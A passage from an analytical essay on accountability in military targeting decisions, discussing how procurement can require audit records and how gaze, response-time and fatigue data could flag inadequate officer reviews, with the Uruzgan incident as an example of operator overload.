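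One analyst made these assessments, and a real program office might demand an oversight plan unprompted. But the buyer decides during the planning phase what the contractor must build. If nobody asks then for software that records the officer's assessment before the recommendation, or that links each release to its tests, an investigator may find years later that those records were never kept.

### What attention data could add

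Attention data would be most useful for finding reviews that could not have been adequate. If the civilian estimate never appeared on the officer's screen, or he approved sooner than anyone could read the file, the software could hold the approval and send the case to a second officer. The same check could catch two approvals whose review times overlap. It would work best before the attack, when it may save lives and a false alarm would delay the approval by a few minutes. In a missile attack there may be no time for it.

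These signals could also help inspectors choose cases. A failed gaze check is more informative than a pass, so an inspector who started with the failures would find more careless reviews per hour. She would still need a random sample to catch officers who look at all the information without considering it.

A supervisor can use long eyelid closures, slower responses and the number of hours on shift to decide when to relieve a tired officer. She needs the information that night, so the raw eye data would not have to be kept for long, and officers would have less reason to fear the system.

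Signs of overload might have been useful in Uruzgan. The captain on night duty at the headquarters supervising the Special Forces team had been in the post for three weeks, and the job usually meant monitoring eight to ten operations at once. According to Geographical Imaginations, he made no entry in the mission log for two hours after 05:36, while the three more senior officers slept. He later told McHale, "I just monitored and saw what happened". A count of his open operations and unanswered messages could have triggered a call to wake one of the senior officers.
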